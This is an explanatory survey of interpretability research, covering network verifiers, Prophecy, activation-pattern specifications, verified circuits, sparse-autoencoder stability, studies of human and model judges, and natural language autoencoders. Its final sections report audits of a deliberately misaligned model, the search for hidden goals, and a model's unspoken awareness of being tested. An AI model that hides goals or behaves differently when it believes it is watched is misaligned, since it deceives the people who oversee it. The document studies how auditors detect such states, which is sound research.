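Interventions and varied inputs test a description only in the cases that somebody tries. A network verifier tries to prove a statement for every input in a stated set, even if the set is infinite. The statement has to be a formula about numbers, which is easy to write for some claims about components and very hard for others.

### What a network verifier does

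Take a tiny network with two inputs, x and y, and two neurons:

a = max(0, x − y)

b = max(0, x + y)

Its output is z = b − a. Suppose x and y can each be anything from 0 to 1, so the possible inputs fill a square. Verifiers call such a region a box in any number of dimensions. The goal is to prove that z is never negative. Running the network on a million points in the square would give good evidence for this but wouldn't prove it.

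The method that needs the least computation tracks only the smallest and largest possible value of each quantity. Since x − y lies between −1 and 1, a lies between 0 and 1. Since x + y lies between 0 and 2, so does b. The smallest b minus the largest a is −1, so this method proves only that z ≥ −1. But b is 0 only when x and y are both 0, and a is 1 only when x is 1, so b can't be 0 while a is 1. The method doesn't account for this because it bounds a and b separately, even though both neurons have the same inputs.

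A better method tracks the inputs that a and b share. In this square, max(0, x − y) lies between (x − y)/2 and (x − y)/2 + 1/2. So a = (x − y)/2 + e, where e is an unknown error between 0 and 1/2. Subtracting a from b = x + y gives z = x/2 + 3y/2 − e, which is at least −1/2.

The third method splits the problem into cases. If the first neuron is on (above zero), z = (x + y) − (x − y) = 2y. If it is off, z = x + y. Neither value can be negative, which completes the proof.

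| Method | Range it proves for z |
|---|---|
| Smallest and largest values | −1 to 2 |
| Straight lines plus an error | −0.5 to 2 |
| Separate cases for on and off | 0 to 2 (exact) |

None of these methods can prove a false statement, but the first two can fail to prove a true one. Splitting into cases is exact for networks of this kind, but every neuron that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases, so 50 such neurons could produce 2^50 cases, about a million billion. Good verifiers skip most of them, but the problem is still so hard that verifiers for larger networks usually rely on methods that can fail to prove true statements. CORA, the verifier used in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026), encloses each neuron with a straight line plus an error.

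### Prophecy

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method behind Prophecy, a tool that proposes rules about neurons and then tries to prove them. Each rule has the form "if these neurons are on and those are off, the network gives this output".

Their worked example begins with the same two neurons, a and b. Two further neurons and an output layer turn their values into scores for class 1 and class 2. Prophecy records what happens on five inputs:

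| Input (x, y) | a | b | Does the network choose class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |

A decision-tree learner looks for patterns that always go with one answer. Inputs that turned both neurons on got both answers, so that pattern gives no rule. The two inputs that turned a on and b off both got class 1, which makes that pattern a likely rule. To prove it, we use the fact that the later layers receive only a when b is off, so the scores are a/2 for class 1 and −a/2 for class 2. Class 1 therefore scores higher whenever a is on and b is off. The proof extends the rule from the two observed inputs to every input with x > y and x + y ≤ 0, which is an infinite wedge of the plane.

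On larger networks, Prophecy takes the rules that the largest number of observed inputs follow and passes them to a verifier, which in 2019 was Reluplex. If Reluplex finds a counterexample, Prophecy narrows the rule to cover fewer inputs, much as an exception narrows an English description. It first adds conditions on other neurons in the layer that were in the same state for all the observed inputs that follow the rule. If that fails, it fixes the whole layer to the pattern of one of those inputs, and it discards the rule only if this fails too.

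The main test used a network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, which advises drones how to turn to avoid a collision. Among 384,221 inputs, 109,417 matched one learned rule about the fifth layer, which predicted the advice "clear of conflict". The verifier could not prove that rule, but it proved a narrower version that fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons and so may cover far fewer inputs. Gopinath and colleagues also proved 3,600 rules that fix neurons in the earlier layers too. These came from 5,532 inputs, or about 1.5 per rule, so many of them did little more than describe a single input.

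The rule about the fifth layer was still useful for other proofs. Reluplex took 31 minutes to prove directly that the network gives "clear of conflict" throughout a certain range of distances, angles and speeds. Proving it in two steps took seven minutes, five to show that the narrower rule implies the advice and two to show that all those inputs satisfy the rule. People could also understand some of the rules. For example, at one distance and pair of angles, the advice did not depend on either aircraft's speed. Experts on the system had not known this, but confirmed that it was correct. They could judge it because each input to this network is a named physical quantity.

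In *Prophecy*, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) describe a newer version that works with a later verifier, Marabou, and allows conditions such as "this neuron is above 2,202.6". They tried it on a small network that reads handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. The network's last two layers have 32 and 10 neurons. A rule for the digit 5 had 12 conditions and covered 4,332 training images, and Marabou proved it in 15 seconds. On new images, the rule had 100% precision and 78.18% recall. For a rule about the digit 2, Marabou ruled out six of the nine wrong digits and ran out of time on the other three.

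These proofs cover only some possible images. The tool first finds the smallest and largest value of each pixel and neuron among the supporting images, and uses Marabou to try to prove the rule within those ranges. If that fails, the tool fixes the neurons to their values for one image and tries again. If that also fails, it fixes the pixels too. The last attempt always succeeds, because it concerns one image that the network has already classified. A user who sees that a rule is "proved" therefore needs to know which attempt succeeded.

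Gopinath and colleagues also looked for rules in CLIP, a much larger model that matches images to text, but did not try to prove them. They recorded 263,168 activations for each of 497 images and looked for rules that predicted whether CLIP would classify the image correctly. The rule for correct answers and the rule for mistakes both had 100% precision on the training images, though the second caught only 44% of the mistakes. On new images, their precision fell to 67% and 36%, respectively. With so many neurons and so few images, some combination of thresholds is likely to pick out only correct answers, or only mistakes, by luck.

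### Activation patterns as specifications

Most work on network verification starts from a single image. The specification is that every image close to it should get the same classification, where "close" means that no pixel changes by more than some amount ε on a scale from 0 to 1. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, call this overfitted because it certifies only the surroundings of the chosen images. Daikon overfits in a slightly different way, since its accidental rules are false on new inputs, while this specification doesn't apply to them.

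In MNIST, any two images of the same digit differ by well over 0.05, the largest radius ε used in a 2021 competition for network verifiers. Even if a verifier certified the region within that radius of every training image, those regions would contain no test images. Making the regions larger doesn't solve this, because a larger region can include images that the network misclassifies, such as an image within 0.2 of a 1 that it classifies as an 8.

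Geng and colleagues instead specify a class by its *neural activation pattern*, a list of neurons that should be on and neurons that should be off. They run the network on all the training images of a digit. If at least a share δ of them turn a neuron on, the pattern requires it to be on, and if at least a share δ leave it off, the pattern requires it to be off. The other neurons can do anything. Lowering δ brings more neurons into the pattern, so fewer images match it. The table shows the patterns for the digit 1 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons:

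| δ | Test images of a 1 that match | Test images of other digits that match |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 of 1,135 (99%) | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 of 1,135 (84%) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 of 1,135 (40%) | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 of 1,135 (11%) | 0 |

For δ = 0.99, Marabou proved for all possible images that if an image matches the pattern, the network classifies it as a 1. The proof covers 84% of the test images of that digit, compared with none for the usual specification. Marabou also proved that no image can match the patterns of two different digits, although some images can when δ = 1.

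Geng and colleagues suggest that the pattern could serve as a candidate machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. But because the pattern consists of the network's own neurons, it defines something the network classifies as a 1. If the network learned to classify some sevens as ones, those sevens could match the pattern and the proof would still be correct.

### Finding smaller patterns

A pattern with many unnecessary conditions excludes images that the proof could cover. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looks for patterns in which every condition is necessary for the proof. Its basic method removes the neurons' conditions one at a time, uses Marabou to check whether the proof still works, and restores the condition if it doesn't.

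Removing a condition can only let in more inputs, so if the proof fails without one condition, it will also fail without that condition and others. The method therefore needs only one pass through the neurons and never has to recheck one it has kept. It may not find the shortest possible pattern, because going through the neurons in a different order can give a different result.

The basic method needs one call to the verifier for each neuron in the starting pattern. A faster version removes random groups of conditions at once. A third version begins with images that the network misclassifies and keeps the neurons whose states in those images differ from the pattern, because only those conditions can exclude the images. These are the results for the digit 0 on the same kind of network:

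| Method | Neurons in the pattern | Calls to the verifier | Test images covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pattern, δ = 0.99 | 751 | 1 | 71.51% |
| One neuron at a time | 480 | 751 | 98.78% |
| Random groups | 532 | 33 | 93.01% |
| Comparison with misclassified images | 618 | 15 | 81.32% |

For the digit 1, the basic method reduced the pattern from 745 neurons to 491 and raised its coverage from 70.11% to 98.59%. (The 2022 paper reported a starting coverage of 84%.) In a breast-tumour classifier with four layers of 32 neurons, one pattern shrank from 102 neurons to 31 and the other from 93 to 32.

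So a shorter specification can cover many more new inputs and still have a proof. But the method keeps a neuron if Marabou reaches no answer within five minutes, so some of the 480 conditions may be unnecessary. Even if all are necessary, nobody can understand from a rule with 480 conditions what the network detects. Geng and colleagues also estimated patterns for VGG-19, a large image classifier, using 8,192 neurons in its fully connected layers. No verifier could handle that network, so those patterns have only experimental support.

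### Circuits with guarantees

When researchers test a circuit by replacing the activations in the rest of the network, the result can depend heavily on which inputs and replacement values they choose. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) instead search for circuits that pass the test for a whole range of inputs or replacement values.

They offer two main guarantees, each with a tolerance δ that the analyst chooses:

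- **Inputs.** The rest of the network has fixed values, such as zero. For every input in a small region around the chosen examples, the circuit's output is within δ of the full network's.
- **Replacement values.** The circuit receives one of the chosen examples. Its output stays within δ of the full network's output for that example, whatever values the rest of the network takes, as long as some input in the region could produce them.

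A verifier checks the first guarantee by bounding the difference between the outputs of the network and the circuit when both get the same input. Suppose the proposed circuit for the network z = b − a keeps b and sets a to zero. Its output differs from the network's by exactly a, which can be anything from 0 to 1 in the square. The verifier would accept this circuit for δ = 1 and reject it for δ = 0.5. But a researcher who tested only inputs with x ≤ y would see no difference.

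Hadad and colleagues compared circuits found by testing sampled inputs with circuits found by proof. They used four small image classifiers from the verification literature. The components were neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the others. A filter is a group of neurons that detects the same local pattern anywhere in an image. The proved circuits all held throughout the region of inputs by construction, and the third column below shows how many of the sampled circuits did too.

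| Images | Average size, sampled and proved | Sampled circuits that held | Average time, sampled and proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 16.5 and 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s and 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 and 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s and 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 and 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s and 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 and 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s and 180 s |

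The proved circuits needed at most about three more components on average than the sampled ones, so most of the sampled circuits were wrong by only a few components. The second guarantee gave similar results. Of the circuits that passed with the other activations set to zero or to their averages, only 33% to 63% held for the whole range of replacement values. The proved circuits were again about the same size, but took between three minutes and an hour and a half on average to find.

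They also examine what it means for a circuit to be as small as possible. Suppose a network has three components that output p, q and q, where each value is 0 or 1, and combines them so that two equal values cancel out, leaving p. Removing only one copy of q can change the result, so a search that removes one component at a time could keep all three, even though removing both copies would still give p.

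The search for smaller activation patterns avoids this problem because removing a condition can only make the proof harder. Hadad and colleagues show that the same reasoning works for circuits if the circuit meets both guarantees together and the range of replacement values includes any mixture of activations from different inputs in the region, even one that no single input produces. This gives a stronger guarantee about size, but the circuit may have to handle states that the network never reaches.

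### Stand-in networks under paraphrase

Ladner and Althoff apply verification to language models. They study sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five open models with 124 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and ask whether the active features stay the same when somebody rewords a sentence.

The researchers chose one word in each sentence, preferring words with many dictionary meanings, and paraphrased the sentence at three levels. A minor paraphrase replaces one word before the chosen word with a synonym. A medium paraphrase replaces all the content words before it. In a major paraphrase, a language model rewrites the sentence but keeps the chosen word. The researchers recorded the model's activity at the chosen word for all the paraphrases, drew a box around the recorded values, and searched the box for the point where the 20 most active features changed the most.

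Their measure of overlap is the number of features in both top-20 lists divided by the number in at least one. If ten of the 20 features stay, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives averages over each model's layers:

| Model | Stand-in | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
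| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

GPT-2's autoencoder was the least stable. In its worst layer, the overlap was 0.27 for minor paraphrases and 0.05 for major ones, which means it kept about eight and two of the 20 features, respectively. The search was designed to find bad cases, so these figures don't show the effect of a typical synonym. The box also contains combinations of activity that none of the paraphrases produced, but the search may have missed an even worse point.

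Stable features would not be enough to make a stand-in trustworthy. If the same 20 features were active on every input, the overlap would always be 1, and the features would reveal nothing about the model. So Ladner and Althoff also measure how closely each stand-in matches the part of the model it imitates. Let M(h) be the output of a layer of neurons when its input is h, and T(h) the transcoder's output. The two are *δ-equivalent* over a region if, for every h in the region,

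largest entry of |M(h) − T(h)| ≤ δ

For an autoencoder, h replaces M(h). A small δ means the stand-in is faithful everywhere in the region, including at untested points.

The smallest δ for which this holds is usually too hard to calculate, so Ladner and Althoff use the verifier to prove an upper bound and a search for counterexamples to find a lower one. For the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B, whose autoencoder has 131,072 features, the median lower and upper bounds were 0.055 and 0.225 for minor paraphrases, and 0.187 and 1.935 for major ones. For GPT-2's autoencoder, the proved bound in layer 1 was below 1, about as large as the changes that rewording caused in the model's own activity. In later layers the bounds were much larger. The lower bound rose too, so the increase can't be due only to the verifier overestimating δ. Ladner and Althoff think the later stand-ins are arguably too inaccurate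 to support meaningful interpretations.

They then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the error region that the verifier calculates. This lowered the proved bound by about 90%, but the median bound was still about 50. The average number of features active on an ordinary sentence also fell from 74 to 14, though the autoencoder became slightly worse at reproducing unaltered sentences.

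Retraining did much less to keep the same features active. The verifier can prove that a feature stays in the top 20 if fewer than 20 other features could reach its lowest possible activity in the region. Only two or three of the original 20 features passed this test. The others may also stay in the top 20, because the test compares a feature's lowest possible activity with its competitors' highest, and these may not occur together.

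Some of the feature changes may also be correct. GPT-2 itself changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the minor paraphrases. If the model treats two wordings differently, a faithful stand-in should show different features for them. Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number of provably kept features mainly to this fragility in the model. An auditor can't tell from the overlap alone whether the model or the stand-in is responsible for a change in features.

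Each of these proofs covers one layer, within a box drawn around activity that the researchers recorded there. None follows a set of sentences through the whole model. That would require showing that every output of one verified layer falls inside the verified box for the next, and the boxes are still too small. At layer 6 of GPT-2, they would need to be about five times larger. A faithful stand-in could also lack a feature for a dangerous topic, and the proof would not reveal the omission.

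### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Researchers can use an explanation of how a model works to prove something about the whole model, rather than checking the explanation after it is written. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small one-layer transformers to pick out the largest number in a short list, then used explanations of how the models work to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy over all possible lists.

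Running a model on every possible list would also prove how accurate it is, but this takes a lot of computation and doesn't require understanding how the model works. If each list has four numbers, each with 64 possible values, there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, lists. Suppose the explanation is that the model attends mainly to the largest number and copies it. A proof based on this could check how much more the model attends to one number than another for each of the 64^2 = 4,096 pairs, and then bound the effect of everything else.

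Using an explanation to shorten a proof makes the bound less precise. The proof has to assume that each small effect the explanation ignores does as much harm as possible, and these allowances add up. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing the proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. Researchers can therefore score an explanation by the length of the proof and the tightness of its bound, without asking a judge whether the explanation sounds right.

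Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used the same approach in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2025). Their networks had one hidden layer and learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. The explanation of how the networks worked led to a proof of at least 95% accuracy for 45% of them, and this method was about three times faster than trying every input. Earlier explanations of such networks had not been enough to prove any useful bound on accuracy.

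### Giving a description a formal meaning

An ordinary program can compute the exact right answer for both of these tasks. The claim "this neuron is active on words to do with boats" isn't defined that precisely, so before a verifier can check it, somebody has to choose the cut-off for "active", the list of words and the surrounding text to allow. One possible version is "in every passage of up to 64 tokens that ends in *boat*, *ship* or *ferry*, the activation is above 2".

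A verifier could try to prove that formula, but it doesn't quite match the original description. It leaves out *anchor*, so it may be true even if the neuron ignores that word and the description is wrong. It also includes *ship* in "the order is ready to ship", so it is false if the neuron is inactive on that sentence, even though most people would say the description is fine. The formula also leaves out the other half of the description, that the neuron is inactive on everything else. Proving that half would require defining all the text that has nothing to do with boats.

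Developers train a neural network because they can't write a precise definition of what it should recognise, but a verifier needs that definition to check the network. Geng and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem. Even "a similar input" is hard to define. In their 2022 paper, they ask whether an image and a cropped copy of it should count as similar, or two sentences that differ by one synonym. The paraphrase experiments depend on the answer for sentences, and replacing a word with a dictionary synonym can change a sentence's meaning.

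Restricted description languages solve part of the problem. In Boggust and colleagues' semantic regexes, a computer can check exact strings and word forms, but not whether a word belongs to a category such as "musician". A second neural network could decide what belongs in the category, as a language model did for the artificial concept functions in FIND. But a proof would then show only that the two networks agree, and both could be making the same mistake.

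Descriptions of what a component causes can be easier to formalise. For example, the Llama model's weights are enough to show whether the output vector of the neuron that adds the name *John* directly raises the score for *John*. Proving that *John* becomes more likely in every passage is much harder, because the verifier would also have to bound how all the later layers respond. The Llama model has eight billion parameters. The largest model that Ladner and Althoff verified has 2.6 billion, and they checked only its stand-ins, one layer at a time.

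## Studies of human and model judges

Few descriptions of network components are turned into formulas that a verifier could check. Usually a person or another language model reads the description and decides whether to believe it. Software engineers have tested how well people judge inferred rules, and people did poorly.

### Thirty students and Daikon's invariants

In *Understanding User Understanding* (2012), Staats, Hong and colleagues asked 30 students to sort Daikon's invariants into correct and incorrect ones. Eleven were graduate students at KAIST, a South Korean university, and 19 were undergraduates at Kyungpook National University. Each student got one of three Java classes, which were StackAr (the stack from the ESC/Java experiment), Matrix (from a linear algebra package) and PolyFunction (which represents polynomials).

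The researchers ran Daikon on 1,000 random tests per class, few enough that many of the inferred invariants held only by chance. Between 65% and 83% of the invariants were correct. The students first spent 20 to 25 minutes studying the code and writing five invariants themselves. They then had 35 or 60 minutes to mark between 84 and 127 inferred invariants on a paper printout, and could leave any of them blank. The researchers told them to assume the program was right, so an invariant counted as correct if the existing code could never break it.

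The researchers also had to determine which invariants were correct. None of the roughly ten static checkers they tried was usable, so they searched for counterexamples to each invariant with 100,000 random tests, and then with a second test generator that ran for 24 hours. Three of them examined every surviving invariant by hand, looking for a counterexample or a reason why none could exist. The invariants they labelled incorrect are certainly incorrect, but a few of those labelled correct may have counterexamples that nobody found.

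The table shows the average share of invariants that students misjudged, counting only firm answers:

| Class | University | Correct invariants misjudged | Incorrect invariants misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackAr | KAIST | 9.1% | 44.5% |
| Matrix | KAIST | 24.1% | 26.1% |
| PolyFunction | KAIST | 28.6% | 53.9% |
| StackAr | Kyungpook | 25.5% | 58.6% |
| Matrix | Kyungpook | 31.0% | 39.9% |
| PolyFunction | Kyungpook | 31.7% | 45.3% |

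The paper's introduction gives 39.8% as the highest figure for correct invariants, but the abstract and the results table both give 31.7%. The 39.8% is probably a mistake, since the closest number in the table is 39.9%, which is the figure for incorrect invariants of Matrix.

The Kyungpook results for StackAr show how little this kind of filtering can achieve. Daikon reported 55 correct invariants and 30 incorrect ones, so 65% were correct. At the average error rates, a student would keep about 41 of the correct ones and 18 of the incorrect ones. About 70% of the invariants kept would be correct, but the student would have discarded a quarter of the correct ones.

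Staats and colleagues had expected students to do worse on incorrect invariants, because a reader who can't think of a counterexample tends to accept the invariant. They were surprised that students also rejected so many correct ones. They could not determine what made an invariant hard to judge. Grades, programming experience and the length of the invariant all predicted errors poorly, and invariants for the two larger classes were not significantly harder to judge than those for the stack.

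More than 80% of the students judged a few incorrect invariants to be correct, mostly because these matched what the code seemed meant to do. For example, StackAr has a routine that reads the top item and returns null if the stack is empty. Daikon reported that it returns null only if the stack is empty. That sounds right. ESC/Java had verified a very similar rule, but only with a precondition that forbade pushing a null. Staats and colleagues had removed all the preconditions, which made the rule false.

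Schiller and colleagues consider the removal of preconditions a major weakness of the study by Staats and colleagues. They argue that without preconditions, students could not easily work out which values a routine might receive, and so could not judge what it would return. Staats and colleagues had removed the preconditions because an outsider can't know what the programmer intended, and because some were so clearly false that they confused people in a pilot study. The study was also small, with three to seven students for each class at each university, and none had seen the code before.

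### Users with a checker or their own code

In an earlier study, Nimmer and Ernst asked 33 people, mostly graduate students, to annotate programs so that ESC/Java could verify them. Daikon's output made them more likely to succeed on two of the three programs. They usually had little trouble removing the wrong invariants Daikon proposed, except where ESC/Java itself handled an invariant badly.

Those users had a static checker, which explains most of the difference. ESC/Java warned them about every annotation it could not prove, so they knew which ones to examine. The Korean students had to find the suspicious invariants unaided, as does somebody reading a list of neuron descriptions. Nimmer and Ernst also did not measure what share of the invariants people judged correctly, so "easy" was only an impression.

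Programmers who know the code might do better than students. In 2014, Schiller and colleagues watched two developers choose among contracts that Daikon had inferred for their own projects. Each spent about an hour with a tool that listed the contracts beside the code and let them insert a contract or mark it as false.

The first developer worked on a news reader. They inserted 13 contracts, 11 of which only required that something was not null, and marked 28 as false. Eight of those 28 stated that a value never changed. The developer relied on intuition and knowledge of the project, and asked for the tool to show the values behind each contract. They left out contracts they believed were true because they wanted to avoid clutter and slower code, and because they thought contracts belonged only on public methods.

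The second developer, who worked on a code search tool, inserted 35 contracts and marked none as false. At least one, a precondition that a piece of text always had the same value, was wrong. This developer chose contracts by asking how other people might misuse a method and how future versions of it might fail.

Two developers are too few to estimate an error rate, and Schiller and colleagues did not check every decision. But both developers were mostly deciding which contracts were worth having rather than which were true. Neither began to use contracts for anything new. The first wanted contracts to help find bugs in code that runs several tasks at once, but still rejected those on private methods, even though they would have helped locate the bugs.

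### People reading component descriptions

In most studies of neuron descriptions, people judge whether a description fits some examples. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) reports a typical survey, in which three paid raters saw the ten images that most activated a vision neuron and scored its description on a five-point scale. The survey covered up to 200 neurons in each of five layers of two networks, and on average the raters agreed with the descriptions. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), raters scored four rival descriptions of the same ten images, such as "blinds" and "monochrome patterns", and then picked the best so that the researchers could check that the scores were consistent.

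Raters in these surveys see only images that activate the neuron, so they cannot detect a description that is too broad. As Oikarinen and colleagues point out, the surveys measure only recall. *Beyond Top Activations* avoids this problem by comparing people's ratings with the neuron's activity across all inputs.

Even careful readers can't see everything a feature responds to. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), a language model wrote new passages to resemble the text that activates each feature. People then rated some passages that had activated the feature and 62 of those that had not, without knowing which were which. They called 79% of the 62 indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated it. The researchers used this result to show that their generated passages were a fair test. It also means that readers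 could hardly tell which passages would activate the feature, although every feature had a description that scored at least 0.9.

Experts have similar difficulties. *DECODE* (2026) describes experts reviewing descriptions with a tool that shows a feature's examples, its scores and several models' explanations. The experts relied little on the scores when making decisions. One expert compared two features and found that the first was active on words beginning with "sta", such as *station* and *static*, but apparently not on *state*, which activated the second. Each description was accurate, but the expert could see the odd boundary only by reading them together. Another expert read the models' explanations first, saw the suggestion "missing", and looked for that pattern in the examples, where it rarely appeared.

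In the largest of these experiments, which did not involve neurons, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*) showed 200 people explanations of how an artificial classifier sorted graphs of values over time. The explanations highlighted the parts that supposedly mattered, and were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Participants then predicted the classifier's decisions. Fewer predicted well when the explanations were less correct, but even fully correct explanations helped only some participants do much better than chance. Some predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used. Participants' self-ratings tracked their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, so those given flawed explanations also lacked a reliable sign that something was wrong.

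None of these studies gave people a mixture of correct and incorrect component descriptions and counted how many of each they accepted, as Staats and colleagues did with invariants. Boggust and colleagues kept their user study small because they were comparing formats, not measuring reliability. There is therefore little evidence that people can recognise a wrong description of a neuron or feature.

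### Language models as judges

Language models do most of the judging, because nobody can read millions of descriptions. Researchers often compare the model's judgments with those of a few people, and how closely they agree depends heavily on the question.

The most favourable results come from narrow questions. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a model judged whether raising a feature's activity had produced a particular effect in each piece of generated text. Against a human annotator's labels, the model had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.98, and two human annotators agreed on 93% of samples. But the annotators saw the model's own note describing the effect, so the comparison shows that the model applied its note much as a person would, not that a person would have noticed the same effect.

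*C²R* (2026) reports that, in a study of 30 features, GPT-5-mini matched three human annotators on 97.3% of predictions about whether a feature would be active. However, two judges could match often without much skill if most of the right answers were "inactive". The correlation between human and model scores was a more modest 0.74.

Broader questions produce more disagreement. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), a large Qwen model and three psychologists reviewed the same 723 candidate features, and the psychologists resolved their disagreements through discussion. The model accepted 286 features, the psychologists accepted 138, and 103 were accepted by both. The model found 75% of the features the psychologists accepted, which the paper emphasises, but the psychologists rejected 64% of the features the model accepted, so the model's approval was weak evidence that a feature was valid.

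In tests of the DAFI agent, *From Input to Output* compared a language model's pass-or-fail verdicts on 40 features with those of two people and found agreement of 95% and 92.5%. When a second language model judged 250 features, it agreed with the first on only 80.4% of pass-or-fail verdicts, so switching judges would have changed the verdict on about one feature in five.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

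Agreement between judges doesn't prove that a description is true, because they may all find the same wrong description convincing. In 2020, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguished an explanation's *plausibility* (how convincing people find it) from its *faithfulness* (how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output). An explanation can have either without the other. The rule about StackAr returning null was plausible but false, while a correct description of a neuron as a mixture of 40 unrelated tokens might convince nobody.

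The ratings above mostly measure plausibility. To measure faithfulness, researchers have to compare the description with evidence that doesn't depend on a reader's impression, such as the component's activity on new inputs or the effect of an intervention.

### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, introduced a method meant to replace the reader's impression with an automatic test. A natural language autoencoder describes the model's internal activity at one token and one layer, not a single component. It uses two modified copies of the model. The first, the verbaliser, receives the activity as a list of numbers, h, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and produces an estimate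 of h, called ĥ. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of |h − ĥ|².

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, so the developers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. The autoencoders for three Claude models recovered 60–80% of the variation in h.

The developers use the descriptions to generate hypotheses, which they test in other ways, and do not treat a good reconstruction as proof that a description is true. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activity at the end of that line suggested a plan to rhyme it with *rabbit*. The developers edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activity.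 This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In another case, an early version of the model answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions had mentioned Russian well before the reply, which led the developers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

The method also helped in a test where AI agents had to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved oddly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents given the descriptions succeeded 12–15% of the time without access to the model's training data, compared with less than 3% for agents not given them.

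Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has read, and that further training did not reduce the rate. They recommend trusting general themes more than details, and statements that recur at several tokens more than those that appear once. On average, deleting a true statement from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to test individual statements.

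### A test that a wrong explanation would fail

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests the wrong thing, because the reconstructor can recover h from text that identifies a state without explaining what it does. They imagine a description that makes two claims, that the state occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the state. Replacing the second with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as much as the new words changed ĥ, whether or not the claim was true.

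Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an earlier experiment on a model that was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers thought one internal feature stood for Texas. When they suppressed it and activated a feature for California instead, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If their explanation had been wrong, the answer should not have changed in that way. Šekrst and Geld conclude that a check supports an explanation only if it could have refuted it.

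Šekrst and Geld argue that the rabbit experiment does not answer this objection. Editing the description changed what the model wrote, but they say this evidence came from the intervention. The reconstruction score would have been just as high for any wording that led to the same ĥ. They accept that the developers check their hypotheses, but argue that such checks are hardest to find where auditors most need them, such as when looking for a hidden goal.

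Their main example is a model's unspoken awareness that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions mentioned testing more often in test transcripts than in ordinary use. These mentions also became more common when the researchers pushed the model's activity towards test awareness, and less common when they pushed it away. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but it could represent artificial wording or a benchmark's format instead of a belief about being tested. The language model that sorted these descriptions agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 examples. This agreement shows that the model interpreted the descriptions as the researchers did, but doesn't establish whether the descriptions were true.

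Two experiments support the claim that reconstruction is a poor test of details. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used one autoencoder's own reconstructor to choose between descriptions. The reconstructor chose the right description over one of a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one false claim added or substituted, it chose the right one only 60.2% of the time. That result comes from 35 comparisons and has a standard error of 6.7 points, so it is hard to distinguish from guessing. The autoencoder wrote the "right" descriptions, so some of them probably contained errors too.

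In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions from an autoencoder for a Qwen model. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. The share of claims that matter is probably higher, because the test often missed even a topic that the activity was known to encode. Rewording a whole description barely worsened the reconstruction, but hiding its content words ruined it, so the score depended mainly on the general subject.

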